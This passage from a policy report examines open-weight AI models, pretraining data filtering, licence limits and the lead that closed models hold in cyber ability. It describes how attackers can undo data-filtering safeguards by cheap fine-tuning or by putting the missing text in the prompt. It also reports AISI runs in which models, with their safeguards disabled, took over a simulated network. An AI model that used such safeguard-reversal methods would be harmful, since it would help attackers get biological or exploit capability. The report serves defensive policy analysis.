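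The US standards institute NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind closed models. Even a lag that short can mean a large difference in ability, as Kimi K3's results show, because closed models had improved so much that spring.

The last row is the most relevant to Project Glasswing. Anthropic had estimated in June that other developers would need 6 to 12 months to match its restricted models. If the comparison was with Mythos Preview, then GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came close to matching it at writing exploits less than five months after Glasswing began. This result covers only one skill in one company's tests, and Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 was much further behind on long attacks.

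### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can build a limit on a model's outputs into its weights by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. A user who removes the model's refusals can access what it already learned, but must teach it anything it didn't.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from sensitive biology papers. The strict filter removed every flagged document, which was 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and kept those it judged harmless, so the filter removed only about 5 per cent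 in that phase.

The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology, as a safe substitute for testing dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

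The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Even so, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that an attacker who has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

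An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models an abstract containing the answer, they could use it to answer correctly. The researchers note that someone who can find such a paper can read it without a model. That point is weaker if the user needs help understanding the paper or combining it with others. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

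Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The creators of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, according to Maiwald and colleagues. Maiwald was also on the fine-tuning team. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody knows how much of the missing ability the fine-tuning restored.

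Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with viral proteins either included in the training data or filtered out. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, from the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size.

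Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive case took up to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 chip achieves 34 per cent of its maximum speed:

24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds, or about 20 hours

At $4 an hour, this costs just under $80. A model about one-fifth as large needed at most 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the cost might become an obstacle for much larger models. The researchers trained each model only once and measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

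Their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family. Restricting access to such data could therefore keep filtering effective for longer, although most of the relevant protein data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a technique that concentrates dual-use knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer could delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users.

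Data filtering is probably less suitable for cybersecurity than for biology. A developer can leave out virology papers without making a model worse at bookkeeping, but leaving out all code would make it unable to program. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its cyber ability grew faster than expected during later training, which also made it better at coding.

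### Restriction by licence

A developer can also publish the weights but forbid some people to use them. Meta did this in 2024 with the Llama 3.2 models that process images as well as text. It did not license them to people living in the European Union (EU) or companies based there, though Europeans could use products that others had built with the models. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation for keeping such models out of the EU, so the exclusion was not aimed at misuse.

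Meta can ask people where they live before they download a model, and it can sue a company that breaks the terms. A large German manufacturer would probably comply, because it has a reputation to protect and Meta could find it. An anonymous user can give a false address or get a copy from somebody else. A licence therefore restrains honest users much more reliably than criminals, whether it excludes a region or forbids harmful uses.

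*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, considers having the government approve licences before developers release weights. Approval could improve a licence's wording, but it would not help anyone find users who ignore the licence. NTIA also recognises that the risks will persist if developers in other countries publish similar models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

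### Whether controls on closed models still matter

Campbell and colleagues worry that restrictions mainly hinder defenders, and for some tasks they already do. Anthropic says that Kimi K2.7, an earlier open model, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests. Blocking such a task on a closed model inconveniences defenders and does little to stop attackers.

A filter still makes a difference for tasks that open models can't do, such as writing complete exploits, which Kimi K3 failed to do. This is a reason to review the filters whenever a better open model appears, and to stop blocking the tasks it can do. Removing every filter because open models can do the easier tasks would also help attackers with the harder ones.

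RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models. This suggests that attackers haven't all switched to open ones, but the evidence is biased because much of it comes from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which can study misuse of their own services. Nobody keeps equivalent records of private copies of GLM-5.3, so closed models would dominate the evidence even if criminals used both kinds equally.

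### What a delay of several months is worth

AISI measures cyber ability partly by the length of task, in a human expert's time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, the best closed models can do tasks 2^(lag ÷ 4.7) times as long as the best open ones:

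- 4 months behind: 2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 times as long
- 7 months behind: 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8 times as long

If an open model can reliably do one hour of an expert's work, a closed one can do roughly two or three. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend, so the difference in ability may be larger, but a larger difference doesn't give defenders more time.

The delay helps only if defenders can use the stronger model in that time, so filters that also block maintainers waste part of it. Defenders must then fix the flaws they find. On Anthropic's dashboard of open-source flaws, the number known to be patched rose by 532 between 22 May and 2 November, while 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At that pace, patching the rest would take nearly four years. Even if four-fifths of those reports were mistaken or already dealt with, patching the remainder would take about nine months. A few months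 are therefore enough to fix the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software, but not every reported flaw.

Developers of open models can briefly delay releasing the weights themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The weights came out on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The partners therefore had 11 days before the public release, less than the two weeks that maintainers needed on average to patch a serious bug reported by Anthropic.

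How long the delay lasts also depends on how easily other developers can copy closed models. If Anthropic is right that Chinese companies advanced by training on Claude's answers, blocking fraudulent accounts protects Anthropic's business and also gives defenders more time.

Defenders may soon need that time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router made the attack easier than intended. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open model that trailed it by 4 to 7 months would match it between January and April 2027.

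### The case for open release

Open release avoids over-blocking by the developer. A freelance penetration tester or a virologist without the right certificate can use the same model as a large company. AISI lists other benefits: users can adapt the model, keep their data private, and study its internals for safety research. Privacy matters to security teams that would rather not have Anthropic or OpenAI store their prompts.

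Defenders have already benefited from open models. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. The win shows that a skilled team can do valuable work without vetted access to a closed model, but it doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

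Open weights also protect users if a foreign supplier or government withdraws a model. When the US government's order shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, a hospital in Canada had no way to keep using it. If the hospital had been running an open model on its own computers, neither the developer nor a government could have switched it off remotely. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), written two days after the order, advised businesses to consider an open model as a backup even if it was weaker. It cautioned that GLM-5.2 could not yet be that backup, because Z.ai had announced the weights but not published them.

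This independence is limited, because the hospital would still rely on the developer for better versions and would need its own hardware and staff. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running such a model must handle access, logging and monitoring themselves. The hospital can do this for its own employees, but it has no control over an attacker's copy. If somebody uses GLM-5.3 to break into the hospital's network, Z.ai can no longer withdraw the model.
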